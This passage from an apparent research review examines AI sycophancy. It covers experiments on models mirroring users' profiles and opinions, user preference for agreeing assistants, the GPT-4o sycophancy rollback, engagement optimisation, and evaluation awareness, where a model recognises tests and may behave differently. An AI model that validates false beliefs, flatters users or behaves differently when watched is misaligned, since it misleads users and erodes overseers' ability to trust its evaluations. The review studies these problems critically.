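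Adding the history made no significant difference overall. But when a model could work out a student's views, its explanations moved closer to them, which is mirroring in the strict sense. Jain and colleagues measured how well each model had inferred a student's politics by having it describe them and asking the student how accurate the description was. Compared with students whose politics a model couldn't infer, those it described very accurately rated its explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their own views.

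The effect is small and comes from two models and 38 students. Students who had revealed their politics in two weeks of ordinary requests may also have differed in other ways from those who hadn't. The prompt asked for only one policy on each subject, so a model could choose one the reader would like without saying anything false about it.

### Somebody else's profile

Jain and colleagues didn't give the models one student's profile with another student's question, so they couldn't tell whether a profile has to fit the user to have an effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 14 models and 953 invented users. A language model wrote messages for each user, containing a doubtful claim that this person might make. The tested models answered every message without a profile, with a one-paragraph profile of the user who supposedly wrote it, and with a profile of someone else. The grader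 that checks whether a claim deserved agreement then assessed the replies.

Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The models were therefore not simply becoming more agreeable whenever they had a profile to read.

All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often with the matching profile, but the increase was only 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement already ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. An average across models is therefore a poor guide to what a user of any particular assistant will experience.

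The effect was weaker when the profile was further from the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues inserted a conversation of 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) between the two. Inappropriate agreement was then 2.42 points higher than without any context if the conversation was about mathematics, science and coding, and 3.53 points higher if it was with the same invented user. Without a profile, conversations with invented users raised inappropriate agreement by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different user, while the technical conversation lowered it by 1.45 points.

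So a matching profile makes models more agreeable, but so does personal conversation in general. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that some context has the same effect even when it contains no information about the user. A matching profile might work by indicating what the user wants to hear. It might also make a doubtful claim more credible, for example by giving the person who makes it a relevant job or experience. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

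Each message was written to get the assistant to agree with a particular invented user, whose profile was short and relevant. Real memories are messier, and much of their content is irrelevant to the next question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore call the experiment a stress test, and the 7-point increase shouldn't be read as an estimate for people using ordinary products.

### The app and the programming interface

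Most researchers use models through an application programming interface (API), which is built for software developers, whereas the public uses an app or a website. The company may add instructions, memory and safety filters to the app but not to the API. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) sent the same *ELEPHANT* prompts to four assistants by both routes. They used 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed and 1,000 of the two-sided pairs. The table combines the rates of validation, indirect criticism, accepted framing and favourable verdicts for both parties.

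| Assistant | Sycophantic in the app | Sycophantic through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Some of the behaviours in these totals are more objectionable than others, since a softened criticism may simply be polite. The two-sided verdicts are more informative about mirroring. ChatGPT cleared both parties 24.2 percentage points more often in its app than through the API. DeepSeek cleared both less often in its app (43.0% of pairs) than through the API (82.3%).

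Klem and Peters repeated each app prompt three times in fresh conversations, and nearly all their conclusions held in every repetition. They suggest that companies' hidden instructions to be warm may explain the higher rates in apps, but they couldn't inspect those instructions. For DeepSeek, they suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony might favour consistent judgements. This is hard to reconcile with their API results, in which the company's model was the least consistent of the four.

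Each of these conversations was a single question and answer. According to Klem and Peters, an earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues used 20-turn conversations and found more overt praise from GPT-4o through the API than in ChatGPT, with almost no difference for GPT-5. The API's advantage may therefore not extend to longer conversations or other kinds of sycophancy. Even so, a low score from the API is poor evidence that the corresponding app behaves equally well.

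### Newer models against those of 2025

Parikh's experiment covers about four years of releases, up to early October 2026, and includes a test of how models respond to users who seek agreement. The user says, "Willow is the better choice, right?" instead of asking neutrally whether it is. In several model families, the older models said yes more often to this than to the neutral question, and the newer ones said yes less often.

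Among 2025 models, adding "right?" lowered agreement by 12 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 8 for GPT-5, but raised it by 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among 2026 models, it lowered agreement by 39 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. DeepSeek's models showed no such change.

This apparent progress is narrow. Every model that agreed significantly less often after "right?" agreed at least as often as usual when the user announced a settled choice. GPT-5.6-Luna, for example, agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often with a settled choice. Replacing "right?" with a hesitant "maybe?" also raised agreement, by 27 points on average. Developers may have trained recent models not to give in to obvious requests for confirmation. If so, a test that always uses the same phrase will make the problem look solved.

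The trend also depends on how the neutral question is worded. When Parikh's user asked "Should I go with Willow?" as the neutral question, models of every generation resisted "right?", and release order no longer predicted how strongly they resisted.

Results from other comparisons are mixed. GPT-5 cleared both parties less often than GPT-4o in *ELEPHANT*, and GPT-5.1 was the only model in Jain and colleagues' study that neither histories nor profiles significantly affected. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both parties in 82% of pairs through the API, while the older DeepSeek-V3 did so in 65%. These figures come from separate studies with slightly different samples, but they give no sign of improvement.

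Companies publish some of their own results in system cards, the documents released with a model. Anthropic reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, while "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for deception about code and behaviour at work but not for sycophancy, though tests under other headings may touch on it.

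None of the independent studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. Even a good result would be hard to interpret for models this recent, because they often recognise tests. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found strong signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. An assistant might correct a user in an obvious test but agree with the same user in an ordinary conversation.

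The best-supported comparison is that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic resist blatant requests for agreement better than their 2025 predecessors. There is much less evidence that the newer models adapt less to preferences that users state plainly.

### Looking for the training step

To see when models learn to adapt, Parikh also tested versions of four open models, including OLMo 3.1 32B, saved at different points in their training. In all four, training after pretraining increased agreement with a settled choice. The largest increase came in OLMo, when its developers trained it directly on comparisons between responses. Announcing a settled choice raised OLMo's agreement by 19 points before that stage and by 42 points after it.

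This is the most direct evidence so far that training on preferences can make a model adapt more to its user. It doesn't show that human approval was the cause, because AI judges can also produce the comparisons used in training. None of the four models developed the resistance to "right?" found in recent commercial models, so their training evidently differs from that of the assistants most people use.

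Cheng and colleagues looked for a cause in preference data. In three datasets of advice requests, 38% of preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected ones. This small difference fits the modest preference for agreement in other audits, but it is a preference for validation in general, which could teach a model to flatter everyone.

The effects of profiles are harder to trace, though earlier training may have determined how strongly a model reacts to them. Neither Jain et al. nor Bhattacharjee et al. compared the same model before and after approval training, so the link between that training and the clearest cases of mirroring remains untested.

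## Experiments on whether users prefer assistants that agree

Preference data shows which replies people chose but rarely what those people believed, so auditing it usually can't show whether raters rewarded agreement with their own views. Experimenters can test this by recording participants' opinions, then randomly assigning each participant to an assistant that agrees with them or one that doesn't. Participants rate their own conversations, as users do when they tap a thumbs-up.

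### An assistant that takes a side

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) report the nearest equivalent of Byrne's bogus-stranger experiment in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK four questions each about one of five topics: quotas for women in leadership, space exploration, taxes on the rich, animal research and limits on hate speech.

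Each participant then discussed the topic with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. Eder and colleagues had instructed the model to argue for a randomly chosen side and to adopt a randomly chosen personality, either extroverted or introverted. Afterwards participants rated the assistant on five-point scales for competence, trustworthiness, warmth, persuasiveness and how satisfying it was to use.

Participants rated an assistant higher when it shared their opinion, and the difference grew with the strength of the opinion. The opinion scale ran from −2 to 2. For participants one point from neutral, averaged over the two sides of the scale, the published regressions imply that agreement raised ratings of trust by 0.53 points, persuasiveness by 0.52, competence by 0.43 and satisfaction by 0.36. Ratings of warmth also rose.

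The participant's opinion and the side the assistant took together explained only 3% to 5% of the variation in these ratings. A preference this small could still matter once optimisation has enlarged it.

The studies of pairs of people left open whether users would discount agreement from an assistant that had already heard their opinion. In the sample conversations that Eder and colleagues publish, the assistant first asks what the participant thinks, then argues its side. Participants still rated an agreeing assistant as more competent, so they discounted its agreement only partly, if at all.

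The disagreeing assistant argued for its assigned side whatever the participant said, and no group talked to a neutral assistant. The difference in ratings could therefore arise because participants liked agreement, disliked being argued with for several minutes, or both.

Matching the assistant's personality to the participant's didn't improve its ratings. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted assistant about equally, but introverts rated the introverted assistant lower than extroverts did. Its ratings from participants one point below and one point above the middle of the extroversion scale differed by about 0.4 points on competence and trust and 0.5 on satisfaction. This contradicts similarity-attraction and gives some support to complementarity, though only for the introverted assistant.

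Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may find it hard to keep a conversation going when the assistant also holds back, and that people may be used to outgoing assistants. Extroversion is only one trait, but on this evidence a company would gain more approval by matching users' opinions than their temperament.

Participants thought agreeing assistants were more persuasive, yet they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. On average they moved 0.2 points towards the side the assistant had argued for. Only 3% had started with no room to move further along the scale, so this limit can't explain much of the difference.

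Regression to the mean might explain more of the change. People who give unusually strong answers tend to give milder ones the second time, whatever happens in between, and in this experiment that would look like persuasion by an opponent. A group that answered the questionnaire twice without talking to an assistant would have shown how much of the change was due to the conversation.

### An assistant told to put accuracy first

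Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary assistant with assistants that agreed with users to varying degrees. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, that differed only in their hidden instructions.

The accuracy-first version was instructed to judge claims on their merits, correct mistakes directly and hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. It was also told to be respectful and brief and to skip unnecessary praise. The mildly sycophantic version was told to start by agreeing and to raise any concerns gently. The strongly sycophantic version was told never to say that the user was wrong. The ordinary version had no added instructions.

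Naveed and Fain first tested all four on existing benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and in this test a simulated user kept arguing for an alternative answer. The other three columns come from *ELEPHANT*, the set of requests for advice and two-sided quarrels.

| Version | Correct on general knowledge | Correct after repeated challenges | Validated the user | Accepted the user's framing | Cleared both parties |
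|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 50.1% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| Ordinary | 54.3% | 59.6% | 78.4% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 94.3% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 94.3% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

All four versions of the model did about equally well when nobody argued with them, so the instructions hadn't damaged the model's general knowledge. The instructions did change how often it gave in when challenged. After repeated challenges, the strongly sycophantic version ended with the right answer on fewer than one question in ten.

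When users stated their own view in questions about language research, even the ordinary version agreed with them 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The accuracy-first version agreed 54.8% of the time, and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%.

It also mirrored users' opinions of work such as poems or arguments. Naveed and Fain compared its feedback with and without a statement of the user's opinion, leaving out pairs that were equally positive. When the user said they really liked the work, the feedback was more positive in 95% of pairs. When they said they really disliked it, the feedback was more negative in 98%. For the accuracy-first version, the figures were 65% and 93%.

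In the first of two experiments with people, 200 US residents each talked with one of the versions about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They then rated the conversation on five-point scales. The accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary assistant on whether it had treated their viewpoint respectfully, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust. The sizes of these differences are quite uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for trust runs from 0.25 to 0.78), but all three are clearly real.

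The strongly sycophantic version scored 0.03 points higher than the ordinary assistant on respect and 0.12 points lower on satisfaction, but neither difference was significant. With about 50 participants per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point, but it would probably have detected a gain as large as the accuracy-first version's loss.

Using these ratings as a reward would do little to make the ordinary assistant more sycophantic, but it would also penalise a change towards the version that held on to correct answers. Optimising for approval might therefore do more to preserve an assistant's agreeableness than to increase it.

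The accuracy scores come from other tasks, and participants never had to choose between a correct reply and an agreeable one, so the findings don't mean that they preferred false answers. Naveed and Fain make the same point about what they call the accuracy-approval gap.

The versions also had little effect on how often people changed their minds. Participants changed their opinion rating in 36% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, 38% with the ordinary one, 36% with the mildly sycophantic one and 39% with the strongly sycophantic one. However, people who talked to the accuracy-first version moved 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposal than people who talked to the ordinary one. They did not necessarily move closer to the truth, or even away from where they began.

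Confidence usually rose, by 0.38 points on average, and the average change didn't differ significantly between versions. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. That difference was significant, but the test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for testing many outcomes. Confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic assistant, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that agreement keeps users from losing confidence.

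In the second experiment, another 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote a draft alone, asked one of the four assistants for feedback at least twice, and revised the draft themselves. A language model then graded the original and revised drafts from 0 to 5, with no information about which assistant had helped.

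The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and their final quality didn't differ detectably between assistants. People who used the accuracy-first version added 15 words, while those who used the mildly sycophantic one added 7. The emails were easy to write, and nearly two-thirds of the writers rated their English as advanced, so better criticism may not have been able to help much.

### A chatbot that challenges

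Most people care more about a disagreement over their own relationship than one over plastics. In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, Hall and Hart had 438 participants choose a relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its usual settings.

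Lee (2026) gives the results in a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Participants were more attracted to the validating chatbot, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts further, which Hall and Hart take as a sign that the participants were thinking harder about the problem.

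The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on attraction, enjoyment and mental effort. This agrees with Naveed and Fain's finding that an ordinary assistant is already about as agreeable as users want. Lee reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so they can't be compared with those in the other two experiments.

People can also feel that they have learned something when they haven't. A chatbot that asks hard questions may seem educational just because the conversation takes effort. Hall and Hart didn't measure whether participants later made better decisions about their relationships.

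Lee says that Hall and Hart lean towards the view that AI validates people because people prefer validation. Their experiment supports the claim that people prefer it, but can't show that this preference caused the default chatbot to validate people, because they compared finished chatbots without training any.

### Disagreement or its tone

The accuracy-first instructions made the assistant disagree more, but also made it briefer and less complimentary. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether participants minded the disagreement itself or how the assistant expressed it.

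The two sycophantic versions both validated users in 94% of replies on the advice test, but after repeated challenges one gave the right answer 45% of the time and the other 9%. Participants rated the two about equally. The only version to lose approval was the one that validated users in just half of its replies. These results would make sense if people react mainly to validation and hardly notice how easily an assistant abandons correct answers when challenged. But four versions are too few to establish this, and the two sycophantic ones may have agreed with participants equally often about the four-day week, a question with no correct answer.

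Warmth can raise approval on its own. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*, people felt closer to a warm, "relational" chatbot than to a default or a factual one, and were more satisfied with the conversation. *Mind the Style* (2026) also reports greater satisfaction with a friendly chatbot than with a direct one. The accuracy-first version's manner could therefore explain some of its loss.

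Agreement also has an effect separate from the assistant's manner. Eder and colleagues assigned the assistant's personality independently of its opinion, so the benefit of agreement they found is an average across outgoing and reserved assistants. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026), people discussed their own personal conflicts with an AI. They trusted and preferred sycophantic models, and this held after controlling for the style of the response.

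In one variation of those experiments, the researchers gave the chatbot a warmer, more informal tone. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that the tone didn't change how much the sycophantic advice influenced people, and that the influence came from the chatbot's endorsement of their actions. This finding is about influence, so people might still like a friendly tone that doesn't affect their decisions.

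The effects of friendliness and agreement may also interact. Naveed and Fain cite three studies, including Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2026), to support the claim that more agreement doesn't always increase trust, and that the effect depends on the task and on how the assistant expresses agreement. A compliment that seems pleasant from a reserved assistant might seem insincere from an effusive one.

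Users therefore seem to mind disagreement itself, and probably a curt delivery as well. These results don't show how much of the 0.78-point loss on respect a warmer accuracy-first assistant would recover. An experimenter could test this by taking a mistaken belief, writing warm and cool versions of both a correction and an endorsement, and showing them to people who hold the belief. If people rated the warm correction nearly as highly as the warm endorsement, developers could get much of the approval without the agreement. They would have to check that the warmth hadn't weakened the correction, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth made models less accurate.

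### Praise or confirmation

Most of this evidence concerns opinions, but an assistant can also mirror a user's self-image. To test whether users prefer such mirroring to praise, researchers would need to identify users whose self-image is negative, because for them the two differ.

Eder and colleagues asked participants how outgoing they were, and Naveed and Fain asked about their opinions and their use of AI. Neither team recorded whether participants thought well or badly of themselves. A self-verification experiment needs that measure and an assistant that evaluates the user. The introverted assistant behaved like an introverted user but didn't evaluate participants.

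Hall and Hart's validating chatbot came closer, since participants were talking about their own lives, but accepting what a person thinks can either flatter or hurt them. If a man believes his partner caused their quarrel, a chatbot that accepts this confirms his view and also clears him of blame. If he believes he ruins every relationship, accepting this confirms a painful view, while telling him he is too hard on himself would be kinder but would contradict him. An average over all participants combines the two cases.

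An experimenter could adapt Swann's method by measuring how good people think they are at writing, then having an assistant praise or criticise a story each of them wrote. Some participants would rate the reply immediately. Others would have time to think before choosing which of two assistants to work with next.

Swann's results predict that participants would rate praise higher when they rated quickly, and that some with low opinions of their writing would choose the critic once they had time to think. The three experiments do not show whether either would happen with an assistant.

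### Ratings, intentions and behaviour

The three experiments measured different parts of user approval.

| Experiment | Ratings | Stated wish to return | Behaviour during the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eder and colleagues | Higher for the agreeing assistant | Not asked | With an assistant that supported the proposal, supporters took more turns than opponents |
| Naveed and Fain | Lower for the accuracy-first assistant; no significant difference between the others | Not asked | No significant difference in the number of exchanges |
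| Hall and Hart, as Lee reports them | Higher for the validating chatbot than for the challenging one | Higher for the validating chatbot than for the challenging one | Longer replies to the challenging chatbot |

Users rated assistants that agreed with them above those that disagreed in all three experiments, but their behaviour showed no consistent pattern. Eder and colleagues report the difference in the number of turns only for the assistant that supported the proposal, not for the one that opposed it. Conversations also averaged 6.25 turns with the extroverted assistant and 5.68 with the introverted one, so an outgoing personality can apparently prolong a conversation without the assistant sharing the user's opinions.

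Naveed and Fain's count of exchanges is a weak test of engagement because they told participants how long to continue. They asked for at least four exchanges per discussion and suggested stopping by the sixth or seventh. A software fault let some people finish sooner, and the average was 3.4. Eder and colleagues' measure was also limited, because they ended every conversation after five minutes.

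In Hall and Hart's experiment, people wrote longer replies to the challenging chatbot but enjoyed the validating one more, so engagement and liking can diverge. A developer who rewarded the length of users' messages might therefore favour the chatbot that users enjoyed less. Length is an ambiguous measure, though, since people may write more because a question interests them or because they feel they must defend themselves.

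Cheng et al. also found that sycophantic advice increased people's desire to keep using the model, which is closer to what companies want to know. But people who say after an enjoyable conversation that they would return may not do so, and people who found a conversation uncomfortable may go back when they have a decision to make. None of the three experiments in the table tracked whether participants used the model again.

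Random assignment makes short sessions good evidence about what causes a first impression. Eder and colleagues, for instance, randomly assigned the side the assistant took, and people with the same opinion rated it differently depending on that side. In a log of ordinary use, by contrast, satisfied users might differ from dissatisfied ones in many ways.

The sessions were too short for participants to learn how far they could trust an assistant's agreement. Someone who uses one for months might notice that it praises every draft, including the ones that editors reject, and stop believing it. Lee suggests that a chatbot that challenges its users might also earn their trust over time. But users could also get used to agreement and become less tolerant of correction.

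Participants were also paid to discuss topics that the researchers had chosen or restricted, and most had little to lose from a bad answer. Contested policies and relationship problems rarely have an answer that a user can check within the session. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory of slanted news, the incentive to agree is strongest when readers can't check, so these experiments probably tested agreement in the conditions where it is most attractive. The emails about headphones and neighbours would have allowed a comparison with a more practical task, but Naveed and Fain report ratings of the assistants only for the policy discussions.

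## What deployed products show about approval and engagement

Unlike the laboratory experimenters, companies can see whether people return to an assistant that agrees with them, but they publish very little about it. Most of what outsiders know comes from one episode at OpenAI, an early experiment on companion chatbots, Anthropic's analysis of its own users' ratings, and a month-long trial by academic and government researchers.

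### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for almost a year. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including improvements to memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the second, more detailed account, it tentatively concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". This fits the theory that agreement can rise when approval gains weight relative to other rewards. But OpenAI published no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed. The company also says memory made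 sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect.

The checks before launch had given conflicting results. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users who tried the update in OpenAI's live comparison (an A/B test) seemed to like it. Some of the experts who test each model by talking to it thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly raise sycophancy. OpenAI was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but its launch checks included no test for sycophancy.

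OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few testers' impressions against good scores and users' approval. It released the model because users liked it, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call". Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback and not considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second account, OpenAI changed its launch rules so that behaviour problems, including problems with personality, can block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, rely more on hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

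Another promised remedy was more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. This would help users who dislike a gushing default, but an assistant that adapts more closely to each user could also mirror them more.

The update seems to have produced both flattery and something closer to mirroring. Users complained that the model flattered them, for example by telling them they were geniuses. OpenAI also says that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and reinforced negative emotions. To do that, a model has to respond to what a particular user feels, and it may give an anxious person and an angry one opposite messages. OpenAI hasn't published figures showing which behaviour was more common, or which one the A/B testers liked.

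### Reported figures on return visits

Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives return rates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* article, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Four said users in the A/B test had preferred the update's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model, known internally as HH, was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

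If the employees are right, the sycophantic model raised both approval and return visits in a live comparison. The report doesn't give the size of the difference, and the model's agreement with users may not have caused it. Engineers had also been trying to improve the model's science, coding and memory, and users might return more often to an assistant that remembers their projects.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rollback returned ChatGPT to a version from late March that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also considered too sycophantic. The company kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors. Comparing ChatGPT's usage before and after the rollback would therefore mean comparing two sycophantic models.

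A *Wall Street Journal* report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, describes an earlier and broader effect. According to the text reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the choices ChatGPT users made between pairs of responses, millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". One person who worked on the model said it had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily active users.

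People who worked on GPT-4o also told the *Journal* that early versions trained heavily on these choices had barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Yet they did far better than expected on LM Arena, the public comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Voters there must have liked something other than greater ability. They may have liked agreement, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters on the site leaned towards agreeable replies, but they may also have liked the friendliness, layout or length of the replies.

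These reports make it fairly credible that training on users' choices increased use of ChatGPT. But they rely on unnamed employees' descriptions of dashboards that no outsider has examined, and they don't isolate the effect of any one feature of the responses.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It described the new model as "less effusively agreeable" and said it used fewer unnecessary emojis. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and one wrote that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend". OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

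OpenAI retired the model again on 13 February 2026. The company said 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still using it every day by then, which Fortune (2026) estimates at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal if most users no longer had access to it. Those still using it were also likely to be the most attached to it, so their reasons for using it may not be typical.

The protests show that some users strongly preferred GPT-4o to its replacement, but they are weaker evidence that users wanted an assistant that agreed with them. The users quoted in the press mostly said they missed a friend or a feeling of being understood. An assistant can give that impression by agreeing, but also by being warm, remembering earlier conversations or keeping a familiar style. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides agreeableness, and the protesters had just lost something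 they used every day. People tend to resent such a loss, whatever the replacement is like.

If many people wanted agreement, ChatGPT might have lost users after the change, and there are some hints that it did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that OpenAI aimed to raise daily use by 5% before the end of the year. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

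But Google released popular new models in the same months, and its Gemini app briefly overtook ChatGPT in the app store. The Decoder reported that by early 2026 Altman was telling employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. Total user numbers depend on competition, marketing and new features as well as the assistant's manner, so neither the slowdown nor the recovery is much evidence of how agreeing with users affects growth.

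### Chatbots selected for engagement

The most detailed public experiment on engagement used a model far weaker than current assistants. It took place on Chai Research's app, where people chat with bots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on users' behaviour to make these bots hold users' attention for longer.

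One reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept a reply without pressing the button for a different one, and a third whether both would happen. The app used best-of-N sampling to pick the highest-scoring of four replies to each message.

Irvine and colleagues gave each system to a separate group of new users, tracked each group for 30 days, and compared the results with those of a group whose chatbot had no reward model. Retention here means the share of users active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation.

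| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% increase would bring that to about 13%. The groups were large, so the gains in retention are very unlikely to be due to chance.

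Selecting replies that kept people talking lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least. Conversation length and retention therefore measure different aspects of engagement, and a company that optimises for long conversations may not retain the most users.

Ratings were a poor guide to engagement in this app. Users could give a reply up to four stars, and 84% of ratings were four stars. In a separate test, a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Models trained to avoid replies with one or two stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Users' ratings apparently helped to identify bad replies but not to distinguish good replies from very good ones.

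This is strong evidence that a company can increase retention by optimising for engagement, but it isn't evidence that mirroring does so, because Irvine and colleagues didn't measure whether the selected replies agreed with users more. The reward model read the recent conversation as well as the reply, so it could have learned to favour replies that suited a particular user's opinions. It could equally have learned to avoid nonsense, which models of that generation often produced and which would make anyone ask for another reply. Engagement also depended on factors unrelated to content, since delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by about 3%.

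### How users rated troubling conversations

More recent field data come from Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study counts people as disempowered when their beliefs become inaccurate, or when their judgements and actions no longer reflect their own values. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 audit of rating data.

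A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations and grade each kind of potential as absent, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, over 95% of the grades were within one level of a human's.

Severe potential was rare. The most common kind was severe potential for reality distortion, where the assistant confirms or supplies false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

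Sharma and colleagues studied how users rated such conversations in a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of positive ratings for these conversations with the average for the whole set. They also looked for signs that users had actually been harmed, such as acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

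| Kind of disempowerment | What happens | Ratings where potential was moderate or severe | Ratings where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant validates or supplies false beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the assistant | Above average | Well below average |
| Action distortion | The user leaves personal decisions to the assistant | Above average | Well below average |

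The ratings in the last column are low partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify harm. People who had come to believe something false mostly didn't regret it, and they rated the conversation well.

Reality distortion, the category closest to inappropriate agreement, occurred most often through sycophantic validation and rarely through fabrication. Users usually sought the validation. The high ratings are therefore consistent with the laboratory finding that people rate an assistant higher when it takes their side.

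The other two categories complicate this explanation. A user who asks whether to leave her husband and gets a firm answer is getting the assistant's judgement in place of her own, which is almost the opposite of being mirrored. Users rated these conversations above average too. They may like confident answers as well as agreement, and they get both when the assistant confidently validates them.

The comparison also can't show that validation caused the high ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and no user rated an alternative reply that corrected them. People who discuss their private lives with Claude may rate more generously than people debugging code, although the pattern was the same within every subject area. Users chose whether to rate, and those who felt validated may have been more likely to do so. The study examined conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether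 these users came back more often.

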